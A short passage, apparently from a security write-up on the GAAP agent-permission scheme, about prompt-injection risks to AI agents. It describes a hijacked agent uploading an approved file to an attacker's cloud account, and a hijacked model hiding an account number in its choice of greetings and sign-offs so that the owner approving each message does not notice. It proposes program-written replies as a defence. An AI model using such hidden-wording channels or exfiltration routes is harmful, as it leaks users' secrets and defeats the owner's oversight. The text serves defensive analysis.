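GAAP is most useful to an owner who trusts the recipients but not the model, because its guarantee depends on correct tool descriptions rather than on the owner noticing anything suspicious in a message. If a tool's description names a cloud company as the recipient but not the account, a hijacked agent could upload an approved file to the attacker's account with the same company, much as in the attack on Claude Cowork.

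Even a careful owner who approves the exact text of each message can't detect a secret that a hijacked model has encoded in its choice of wording, such as "Hi" or "Hello" at the start and "Best" or "Regards" at the end. Ten such choices in each reply carry 10 bits, so three replies could contain the whole account number. For routine messages, the program can prevent this by writing the text itself. It could reply to the friend with a fixed sentence and take the hour from the calendar function, so that the model has no wording to choose.
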